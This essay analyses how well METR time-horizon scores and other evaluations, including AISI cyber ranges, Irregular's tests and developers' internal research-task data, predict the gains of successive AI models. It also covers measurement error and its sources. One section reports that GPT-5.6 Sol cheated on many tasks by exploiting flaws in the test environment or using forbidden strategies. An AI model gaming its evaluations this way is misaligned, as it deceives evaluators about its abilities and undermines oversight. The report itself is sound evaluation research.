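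Computing power for training has grown by about three to four times a year. Horizons that double every seven months grow at a similar rate, about 3.4 times a year. On this argument, reinforcement learning gave models a one-time boost, and growth should return to roughly its old pace in 2026 or 2027. A related argument is that much of the gain comes from letting models do more computation on each task, and continuing to increase that computation also becomes expensive.

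For much of 2025, the scores seemed to show a slowdown. On TH1, the best horizon rose from o3's 94 minutes in April to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, which implies a doubling time of 247 days. Five days after OpenAI released that model, Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which scored 289 minutes. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 137 days. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the general point that METR's chart shows a trend over several years but is too noisy to show one over a few months.

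Claude Opus 4.6 then scored well above the trend, but Lee warned that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact because the score was so uncertain. The Epoch Capabilities Index also shows faster progress since early 2024, so METR's choice of tasks probably does not explain all of the acceleration. Progress could speed up further if AI models accelerate the research that produces their successors.

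Data from real work are mixed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam argues that between June and October, the length of research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend implied. OpenAI estimated that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

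Those figures allow a rough calculation of OpenAI's own horizons. Drawing METR's type of curve through the two success rates for each month, with the tasks set at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is consistent with Naam's claim of slow growth at 80%. But the 80% figures are much less reliable, because they lie far below the task lengths in the data.

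The difference between the fitted doubling times matters less for the next release than for forecasts several years out. Over 90 days, doubling times of 207 and 89 days imply steps of 1.4x and 2.0x respectively. Over a year, they imply growth of 3.4x and 17x.

### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, 113 days later. With a doubling time of 207 days, the expected step is 2^(113/207), or 1.46x. Multiplying o3's 92 minutes by this step gives a forecast of 134 minutes for GPT-5. tdko reported a launch score of 137 minutes, a step of 1.49x.

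The forecast was this close partly by luck. Varying only the doubling time across its 95% interval gives forecasts from about 127 to 147 minutes, and METR's interval for GPT-5's TH1 score ran from 68 to 281 minutes. The rule was less accurate at 80% success, where it predicted a rise from 20 to 29 minutes and GPT-5 scored 25.

On TH1.1, GPT-5's step over o3 was 1.8x, larger than the 207-day doubling time predicts. The 131-day doubling time from TH1.1 does predict 1.8x, but METR used GPT-5's score in that fit, so the match is not an independent check.

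The rule did worse on Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, only 73 days after Opus 4.5. METR had by then published its faster doubling times, and Opus 4.5 had a TH1.1 score of 320 minutes. A forecaster could have made any of these predictions:

| Doubling time | Expected step | Forecast for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 1.28x | 6.8 hours |
| 131 days | 1.47x | 7.8 hours |
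| 89 days | 1.77x | 9.4 hours |

METR's first published value, on 20 February, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours, according to Blockchain News. To get from 320 minutes to 14.5 hours in 73 days, the horizon would have to double every 51 days. In March, METR corrected the score to about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. All three forecasts were too low, but they fall inside both intervals.

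The correction also lowered Opus 4.5's score, to about 4.9 hours in Epoch AI's copy of METR's scores from March 2026. The corrected step is therefore 2.4x, still well above the 1.77x that even the 89-day doubling time predicts.

Much of the prediction error comes from the four public research tasks on which Opus 4.6 improved so sharply. Using only private tasks, METR (2026) put Opus 4.6's time horizon at 7 hours 11 minutes. If removing the public tasks changed Opus 4.5's score as little as it changed most models' scores, the corrected step is about 1.3x to 1.6x. The 131-day doubling time predicts 1.47x, near the middle of that range.

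### Three simple rules compared

OpenAI and Anthropic released five of the flagships counted in the record after o3, the newest model that Kwa and colleagues measured. Those five can test the 207-day doubling time on models that played no part in setting it. They can also test two rules that ignore elapsed time:

- **No change from the record:** the new model will match the best score that METR has published for any developer.
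- **Median past step:** the new model will improve on its developer's previous flagship by the median of all same-developer steps since GPT-4 known at that point.
- **Elapsed time:** the new model will improve on its developer's previous flagship by 2^(days/207).

The table gives each error in doublings. A positive error means that the model scored higher than the rule predicted.

| Flagship | Days since predecessor | Actual step, in doublings | Error: no change from the record | Error: median past step | Error: elapsed time |
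|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 87 | 0.62 | −0.13 | −0.32 | +0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 75 | 0.41 | +0.06 | −0.25 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 113 | 0.55 | +0.34 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 111 | 1.34 | +0.74 | +0.72 | +0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 | 1.29 | +1.02 | +0.65 | +0.94 |
| **Average size of error** | | | **0.46** | **0.41** | **0.40** |

The first four rows use TH1 scores. For GPT-5, the previous record is Grok 4's 109 minutes, because METR had not yet published Opus 4.1's score. The last row uses corrected TH1.1 scores, including about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2, the record holder before Opus 4.6.

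Forecasts based on elapsed time had the smallest average error, 0.40 doublings, so they were typically off by a factor of about 1.3. Switching to one of METR's new doubling times for Opus 4.6 would have reduced the average to 0.36 with 131 days or 0.31 with 89 days. But using 89 days from the start would have given an average error of 0.42, because that doubling time predicts far too large a gain for each of the first three models. Any single doubling time between 131 and 207 days gives an average between 0.34 and 0.40, so the choice within that range made little difference.

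The ranking of the three rules depends heavily on which models are in the test. For Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, elapsed time had an average error of 0.08 doublings, compared with 0.18 for no change from the record and 0.22 for the median past step. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, all three rules predicted steps that were much too small, and the median past step came closest. None of the rules predicted that these two steps would be larger than the three before them.

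Five releases are too few to show that elapsed time predicts the step better than the median past step does. The average errors of the two rules differ by 0.01 doublings, with a margin of error of about 0.2. If the true difference were 0.05, it would take around 60 similar releases to detect it reliably. The five cases are also not independent, because four are Anthropic models and Opus 4.5's score affects two of the steps. If METR's tasks happened to overstate Opus 4.5's ability, its own step would look too large and Opus 4.6's too small.

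More frequent releases will make such tests harder. For a model that comes out 60 days after its predecessor, the rule predicts a step of 1.2x with a 207-day doubling time and 1.4x with a 131-day one. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) said it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. With the 207-day doubling time, a typical step would be barely larger than that.

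## How much of a measured step is error

METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon on TH1.1 at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's at 320, a step of 1.5x. But the 95% intervals run from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and from 170 to 729 for Opus 4.5. These overlap so much that the intervals alone are not enough to show that Opus 4.5 did better.

Some errors raise or lower both models' scores, so they largely cancel when a forecaster divides one score by the other. Errors that affect only one model's score, often the newest's, remain in the measured step.

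### Where the intervals come from

METR calculates its intervals by resampling. It draws task families at random from the suite, so that some appear twice and others not at all, then draws tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks in the same way. It refits the curve to each draw, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. The interval therefore reflects how far the score might have moved if METR had written a different set of similar tasks. METR considers this the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

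The table gives TH1.1 scores. Only the figures for Opus 4.6 include the correction of March 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 minutes | 58–170 minutes | 2.9 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | 4.3 |
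| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12.5 |

The intervals are narrowest in the middle of the suite's range, where a model passes many tasks and fails many others. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures to set an upper limit. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to a report by The Decoder relayed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *METR Benchmarking* also gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

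METR staff have warned against reading much into these scores. David Rein wrote, as Lee reports, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, and that the suite can hardly distinguish between models at that level.

Adding long tasks narrows the interval. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its score on TH1, which had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and 2.3 times its score on TH1.1, which had 31. The much longer tasks in TH2 should also narrow the intervals for today's leading models.

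### The error in a step

The overlap between the GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 intervals is easier to judge in doublings. GPT-5's interval spans 2.04 doublings. A 95% interval covers about 3.9 standard errors (the typical size of a random error), so GPT-5's score has a standard error of 0.52 doublings. The same calculation gives 0.54 for Opus 4.5. The step between the two scores is 0.58 doublings, only slightly more than the standard error of either.

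The standard error of the step depends on how far the two errors move together:

standard error of the step = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

Here *s₁* and *s₂* are the standard errors of the two scores, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

| Correlation between the errors | Standard error of the step, in doublings | 95% interval for the step |
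|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.5x to 4.1x |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.7x to 3.1x |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.95x to 2.4x |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 1.1x to 2.1x |

If the errors in the two measurements were independent, the data would be consistent with Opus 4.5 having anywhere from half to four times GPT-5's horizon. The interval excludes a ratio of 1x, or no change, only if the correlation between the errors exceeds about 0.84.

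The errors in the two models' scores should be correlated because both models attempted the same tasks. If METR included a family of tasks that are unusually easy for AI models, both scores would be too high, and much of the excess would cancel in the ratio. The same is true of an error in a task's human time. Luck in individual attempts does not cancel, and neither does one model's particular strength on a few tasks, such as Opus 4.6's on the public research tasks.

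METR's intervals don't show how large the correlation is, because METR resamples the tasks separately for each model. One draw for GPT-5 may be full of easy task families while the matching draw for Opus 4.5 has mostly hard ones. To get an interval for the step, an analyst would have to use the same draw for both models, refit both curves, record the ratio and repeat this many times. Outsiders can do this because METR has published the results of the individual runs.

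The nine same-developer steps since GPT-4 have a standard deviation of 0.63 doublings, which gives a rough check on the size of the error. If each score had an independent error of half a doubling, those errors alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.7 doublings. So either the errors are substantially correlated, or most of the recorded difference between large and small steps is noise. Nine steps are too few to tell which, but the correlation is probably well above zero because the models are tested on many of the same tasks.

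This also limits how accurate a forecast can be. With a correlation of 0.8, a forecaster who knew the real gain from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 would still have missed the measured step by about 0.27 doublings on average. The simple rules tested above missed by about 0.40.

### New tasks and new testing software

The move from TH1 to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's score by about 55% (0.63 doublings) but Opus 4.5's by only 11%, so the measured step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 fell from 2.1x to 1.5x. The change in GPT-5's score was larger than the whole step between the two models on TH1.1.

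METR noted that the new scores generally fell within the old intervals. This is a weak test because two-thirds of TH1.1's tasks were carried over from TH1, so we would expect close agreement. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's individual runs, counts 155 tasks and 1,707 runs that appear in both data sets and concludes that the data sets are not independent replications. The overlap also makes GPT-5's large change more surprising than it would be between two unrelated suites.

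METR's change of testing software provides a separate check, because METR ran five models on the TH1 tasks with both programs:

| Model | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

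The average change is 0.3 doublings. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.4 times Sonnet 4.5's with the old software and 1.6 times with the new, on the same tasks. METR found a statistically significant difference between the old and new software only for GPT-4o and o3, so luck in the individual attempts could explain Sonnet 4.5's rise. On the expanded suite, three models scored almost the same with both, including o3, which scored 116 and 119 minutes.

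METR's figure for a model can shift slightly even without a new suite or new software. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes (interval 75 to 350) in its assessment of the model, and at 173 minutes (interval 81 to 411) in its comparison of the suites two months later.

### The human times behind the longest tasks

METR treats the task lengths as exact when it resamples, so its published intervals leave out any error in them. For 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had only estimates of the length. Timed lengths are noisy too. In a March 2026 analysis, METR estimated that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length.

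The tasks that METR lists as longest are probably shorter than listed, because the top of any ranking based on noisy measurements contains too many overestimates. A model that completes a task listed at 20 hours may have done work that takes a person ten, but the fit still uses 20. This tends to raise the 50% horizons of the best models.

METR could not remove the noise from its data, so it added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to a suite with no noise. This lowered its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. For the most capable models generally, METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

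The noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so the error does not cancel when Opus 4.6 is compared with them. If the estimate for Opus 4.6 is right, METR's scores overstate its gain over any of those models by a factor of about 1.6. Recent horizons fell by only 10% to 15% when METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, so a few tasks with wildly overestimated lengths do not explain the error.

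### The fitted curve

METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but even strong models sometimes fail them. Fitting the curve to those failures makes all of it shallower. For a model near the top of the suite, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain it.

METR demonstrated the effect by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

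The mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 also made the curves too shallow. METR's software had penalised steep slopes, a form of regularisation. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which widened the measured gap between old and new models. Removing the penalty reduced the step between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 from 2.7x to 2.4x.

METR also tried other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50% horizon for recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A version that gives every model the same slope was best at predicting results on task families left out of the fit. It puts Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours.

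These reductions overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. After the adjustment for noise in task lengths, the estimates for Opus 4.6 from four curves ranged from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. On private tasks alone, the curves gave just over five hours, at the bottom of the published interval. Nearly all of METR's alternative estimates are below 12 hours, while the published interval extends much further above 12 hours than below it.

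A forecaster predicting only METR's next published score can ignore part of this bias, because the next score will contain it too if METR keeps its method. The bias matters when METR changes its method between two scores. It also matters when the new model is closer to the top of the suite than its predecessor was, because the bias grows there.

### Runs in which the model cheats

METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheated, meaning that it exploited a flaw in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. For most models, this has not decided the result. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it did. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold, and calculated the horizon in three ways:

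| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Compared with Opus 4.6's 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 0.9x |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 5.9x |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given | over 22x |

Counting every cheating run as a failure probably underrates the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting these runs as successes credits it with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a model at this level, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

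METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks.

This error does not cancel in a step either, because models cheat at different rates. METR believes the rate also depends on the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks. The standard rule counts runs with cheating as failures, so a model can appear to make no progress because it cheats more than its predecessor, or a large gain because it cheats less.

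### Equal ratios that are not equal gains

Even a perfectly measured ratio may mean different things at different task lengths, because tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found this by fitting a flexible curve to difficulty against the logarithm of human time, where METR fits a straight line.

When fitted to some task families, the bent line predicted results on the others better than a straight line did on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the bent and straight lines gave almost the same success curves.

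The problem affects the early part of the record more than the recent part, because every OpenAI and Anthropic flagship since o3 has a horizon well above 30 minutes, where equal ratios between horizons correspond more closely to equal gains in ability.

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus praised the care with which METR had built its tasks but called the premise flawed, starting with its use of human time to measure difficulty. In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty for AI well across METR's suite as a whole, despite the flat stretch. But they also cite work by METR that found little correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and a study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks that found human time a poor predictor.

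### Realism and the 50% threshold

Other critics accept that METR can measure something but dispute its importance. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the measure provides almost no information about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because the tasks are so unlike real jobs. Besides the automatic scoring, he cites other differences that METR listed: no task involves working with or against other agents, and few have limited resources or penalties for mistakes.

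METR also rates its tasks on 16 features that make real work messy. The average score is 3.2, and no task scores above 8, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

METR accepts that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, but reports that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially from different starting levels. This supports comparing models by the ratio of their horizons, which would stay the same if messy work shortened every model's horizon by the same factor.

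The defence fails if models improve faster on clean tasks than on messy ones, since each step would then overstate the gain in real work. Naam argues that this is happening in research at OpenAI.

Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR says most of the professionals it timed attended one of the world's top 100 universities, which answers doubts about their competence but not about their number. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of attempts at about four per task. The average of four successful attempts would be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80% of the time, based on METR's estimate of the noise. That error is tolerable for the shorter tasks, but the figure doesn't apply to the 26 long tasks that have no human time.

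After METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) that the chart covers only software tasks and that 50% success is a low bar for systems whose main weakness is reliability. He also dismissed the worry that Mythos had "broken" the chart, arguing that the task suite would still have plenty of room to measure progress if METR required 80% or 95% success.

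He is right that the suite has room left at 80%. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about 71 minutes, far below the length of the suite's longest tasks. Switching to the 80% horizon would ease the ceiling problem, but the steps would still be imprecise because that horizon has errors of its own. It changes more than the 50% horizon when METR leaves out the public tasks, and fitting a different curve can double it. Noise in the task lengths also lowers it, perhaps by enough to justify an upward correction of about 20%.

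METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones, for which reliable human times are hard to get. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher levels to follow a similar trend. That is an extrapolation, and Marcus is still right that nobody has the data at 95% or 99%.

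GPT-5 always passes some tasks near its horizon and always fails others, which is typical. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if each attempt succeeded independently at the rate the straight-line fit predicts for tasks of that length. Much of the unreliability on METR's suite therefore comes from models consistently failing particular tasks, which is little help to a user who can't tell in advance which tasks those are.

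## Other tests of long tasks

Much of the error in METR's steps comes from its tasks, human completion times and fitted curve, so forecasters can check a large step against tests that other evaluators built differently. The closest match is from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which also estimates a time horizon, but for hacking tasks and at an 80% success rate.

### AISI's cyber time horizon

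AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. In each task, a model must find and exploit a security weakness in a small, self-contained system. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated the 80% length from the model's success rates across all the tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

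This figure depends on a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task. AISI accepts that the limit makes the figure understate what models can do. Without the limit, the best models pass so many tasks that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published that estimate in December, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave a result between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored well above both trends.

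A doubling time of eight months means growth of 1.3x over 90 days, and one of 4.7 months means 1.5x. AISI also calculated that METR's 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, which is 1.6x over 90 days. So the best models improved at nearly the same rate on both evaluators' tasks. But METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks, and both evaluators use self-contained technical problems, so the agreement may not extend to other kinds of work.

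METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared more varied tasks in July 2025, using published results from nine existing benchmarks. Time horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months, which would be only 1.1x over 90 days. METR considered each result noisy, partly because many of the benchmarks had no data on how long the tasks took people.

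AISI could not tell how far above its trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were because its suite, like METR's TH1.1, had too few long tasks to measure the best models. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 passed five of them on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models' scores marked a new, faster trend.

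### Simulated networks

AISI's harder tests are cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to break into through a long series of steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. AISI reports the average number of steps a model completes and the number of attempts that reach the end.

| Model | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
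| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | finished in 3 of 10 attempts |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which looks like a sudden jump. But steady progress can produce the same result. Suppose that a model has the same chance of getting stuck at each of the 32 steps, that it goes no further once it is stuck, and that each new release halves that chance:

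| Chance of getting stuck at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing an attempt | Chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 9 | 3% | 29% |
| 5% | 15 | 19% | 88% |
| 2.5% | 22 | 44% | over 99% |
| 1.25% | 26 | 67% | over 99% |

Each release in this example improves by the same factor, and the average number of steps rises fairly smoothly. But the chance that at least one of ten attempts finishes the task rises from 1% to 88% within two releases. The average number of steps therefore shows the size of a gain better than whether a model finished.

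The steps in a real range are not equally hard, so one difficult section can stop every attempt. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview, the model got stuck partway through a second range, Cooling Tower, and never completed it. The later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Progress on that one section might account for the whole change.

Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from 7% to 65% after three successes in ten and from 26% to 88% after six. The results on The Last Ones alone are not enough to show that the later version of Mythos Preview was better, though it also did better on Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that new versions of the same model can bring large gains. A forecaster who predicts a named model's score therefore needs to know which version the evaluator will test.

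A higher token limit tends to make the gain from one model to the next look larger, because recent models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones do. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges, 40 times the limit on its shorter tasks, and expected results to improve further with more tokens.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI had meanwhile spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed.

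Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran the same two models on its own tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates for FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, and for CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to carry out a whole operation. The last column of the table below compares the odds of success (successes per failure).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
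|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% | undefined |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 10 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 3.9 |

Odds are easier to compare with METR's steps than percentage points are, because on a METR curve with a fixed slope, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by the same factor. Converting Irregular's results into time horizons would require knowing that factor for its tests. The difficulty grades don't help to estimate it, because they did not match what was hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, which did slightly better on challenges graded hard than on those graded easy.

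GPT-6 Astra clearly beat GPT-5.6 Sol, but the size of the gain depends on the test. Performance went from failure to complete success on Zero Energy but did not improve on the elite challenges, so a forecaster who saw only one of these results would misjudge the overall gain.

Once a model passes a test every time, the test also can't show whether the next model could solve harder problems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 of its completed runs, and that GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two and a half months later, solved it in all 12 of its runs. The only measured gains were in time and cost. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, making it 2.8 times as fast, and its cost fell from $429 to $168.

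AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, on a network where no security team was responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The error was in the range itself, so GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same advantage. The error makes Zero Energy look harder than it was, but it probably doesn't explain the difference between the models.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reported that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts of cyber progress during the year and that the models still beat them.

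### METR's expenditure horizon

A continuous score avoids having to define when a task is complete. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed one called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to make cheap improvements quickly and then stop finding more. With a budget below the horizon, the agent achieves more than a human would for the same money, and with a larger budget it achieves less.

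METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate how much work each record took. Both methods gave a very rough estimate of 16 hours of human work for a 1% speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

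METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 to spend on computing and model use. Each model started from a March 2026 record. The six included OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8. All the runs appeared to make progress, but when METR repeated the measurements, the gains from the two oldest models turned out to be noise.

| Model | Speedup after rechecking | Expenditure horizon |
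|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | none | $0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | none | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 |

At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a speedup of about 4%. The speedrun's maintainer would also have rejected some of the models' changes because they worked only for this exact target. METR estimated that roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's was acceptable, which leaves speedups of about 0.9% and 0.5%.

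These results can't be added to the record of steps, because a gain from zero can't be expressed as a ratio and both developers released other models between the old and new ones in the table. Each model was also run only once, so how much a second run would have differed is unknown.

The ranking of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 by expenditure horizon depends on METR's estimate of human costs. Opus 4.8's horizon is 1.4 times GPT-5.5's if a 1% speedup costs $2,500 of human work, and 1.5 times if it costs $10,000. If it costs $1,000, GPT-5.5's horizon is higher, at $160 compared with $120 for Opus 4.8.

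The test did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out. The AI company Prime Intellect ran both models on a related contest, where the aim is to reach the target in fewer training steps. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* scores each model's best result by the share of a fixed gap it closed. Opus 4.8 closed 39%, Opus 5 54% and Fable 5 82%.

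Fable 5's lead comes largely from a longer run. It took 8.7 days to reach its final best result, while Opus 5 took 2.9 days. After 24 hours, Fable 5's best was 3,010 training steps and Opus 5's was 3,045, with Opus 4.8 behind at 3,180. As in AISI's ranges, the difference between two models depends on how long the evaluator lets them work.

### What developers measure on their own work

OpenAI and Google have published success rates for AI agents on their own staff's research tasks. These figures are not independent, because the companies supply the tasks, run the models and choose what to publish. But the tasks are real work, unlike most of those in outside tests.

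OpenAI's estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. This rise and the rates for longer tasks imply that the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks.

The agreement could be a coincidence, because the set of tasks changes from month to month. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Suppose researchers gave the agents only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing code to serve models (25%). Raising the share of monitoring tasks from a fifth to a half would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 52%, even if the agents did not improve.

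The mix of tasks could also have shifted toward harder ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that OpenAI's researchers were giving agents longer and more complex tasks as 2026 went on. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, since a three-hour task can be routine or very difficult. If researchers gave agents easy tasks in March and harder ones by October, the published figures understate the improvement.

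### Naam's case that real work lags the tests

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses the same company data to argue that test scores greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates of METR's 80% horizon based on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He attributes the gap to the need for automatic scoring, which favours clearly defined tasks over the messy ones common in everyday work. METR similarly said in 2025 that benchmarks are easier than real work partly because tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train on.

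The 33-fold gap relies on a projection. It implies a METR horizon of about nine hours at 80% success, but the longest in Naam's copy of METR's chart is about four hours, for Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although newer models would presumably have scored higher.

The two measures may also count human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project and therefore much slower than those who maintain it. If OpenAI's time estimates assume researchers who know their own code, this could explain much of the gap. Naam accepts that it might account for a factor of ten.

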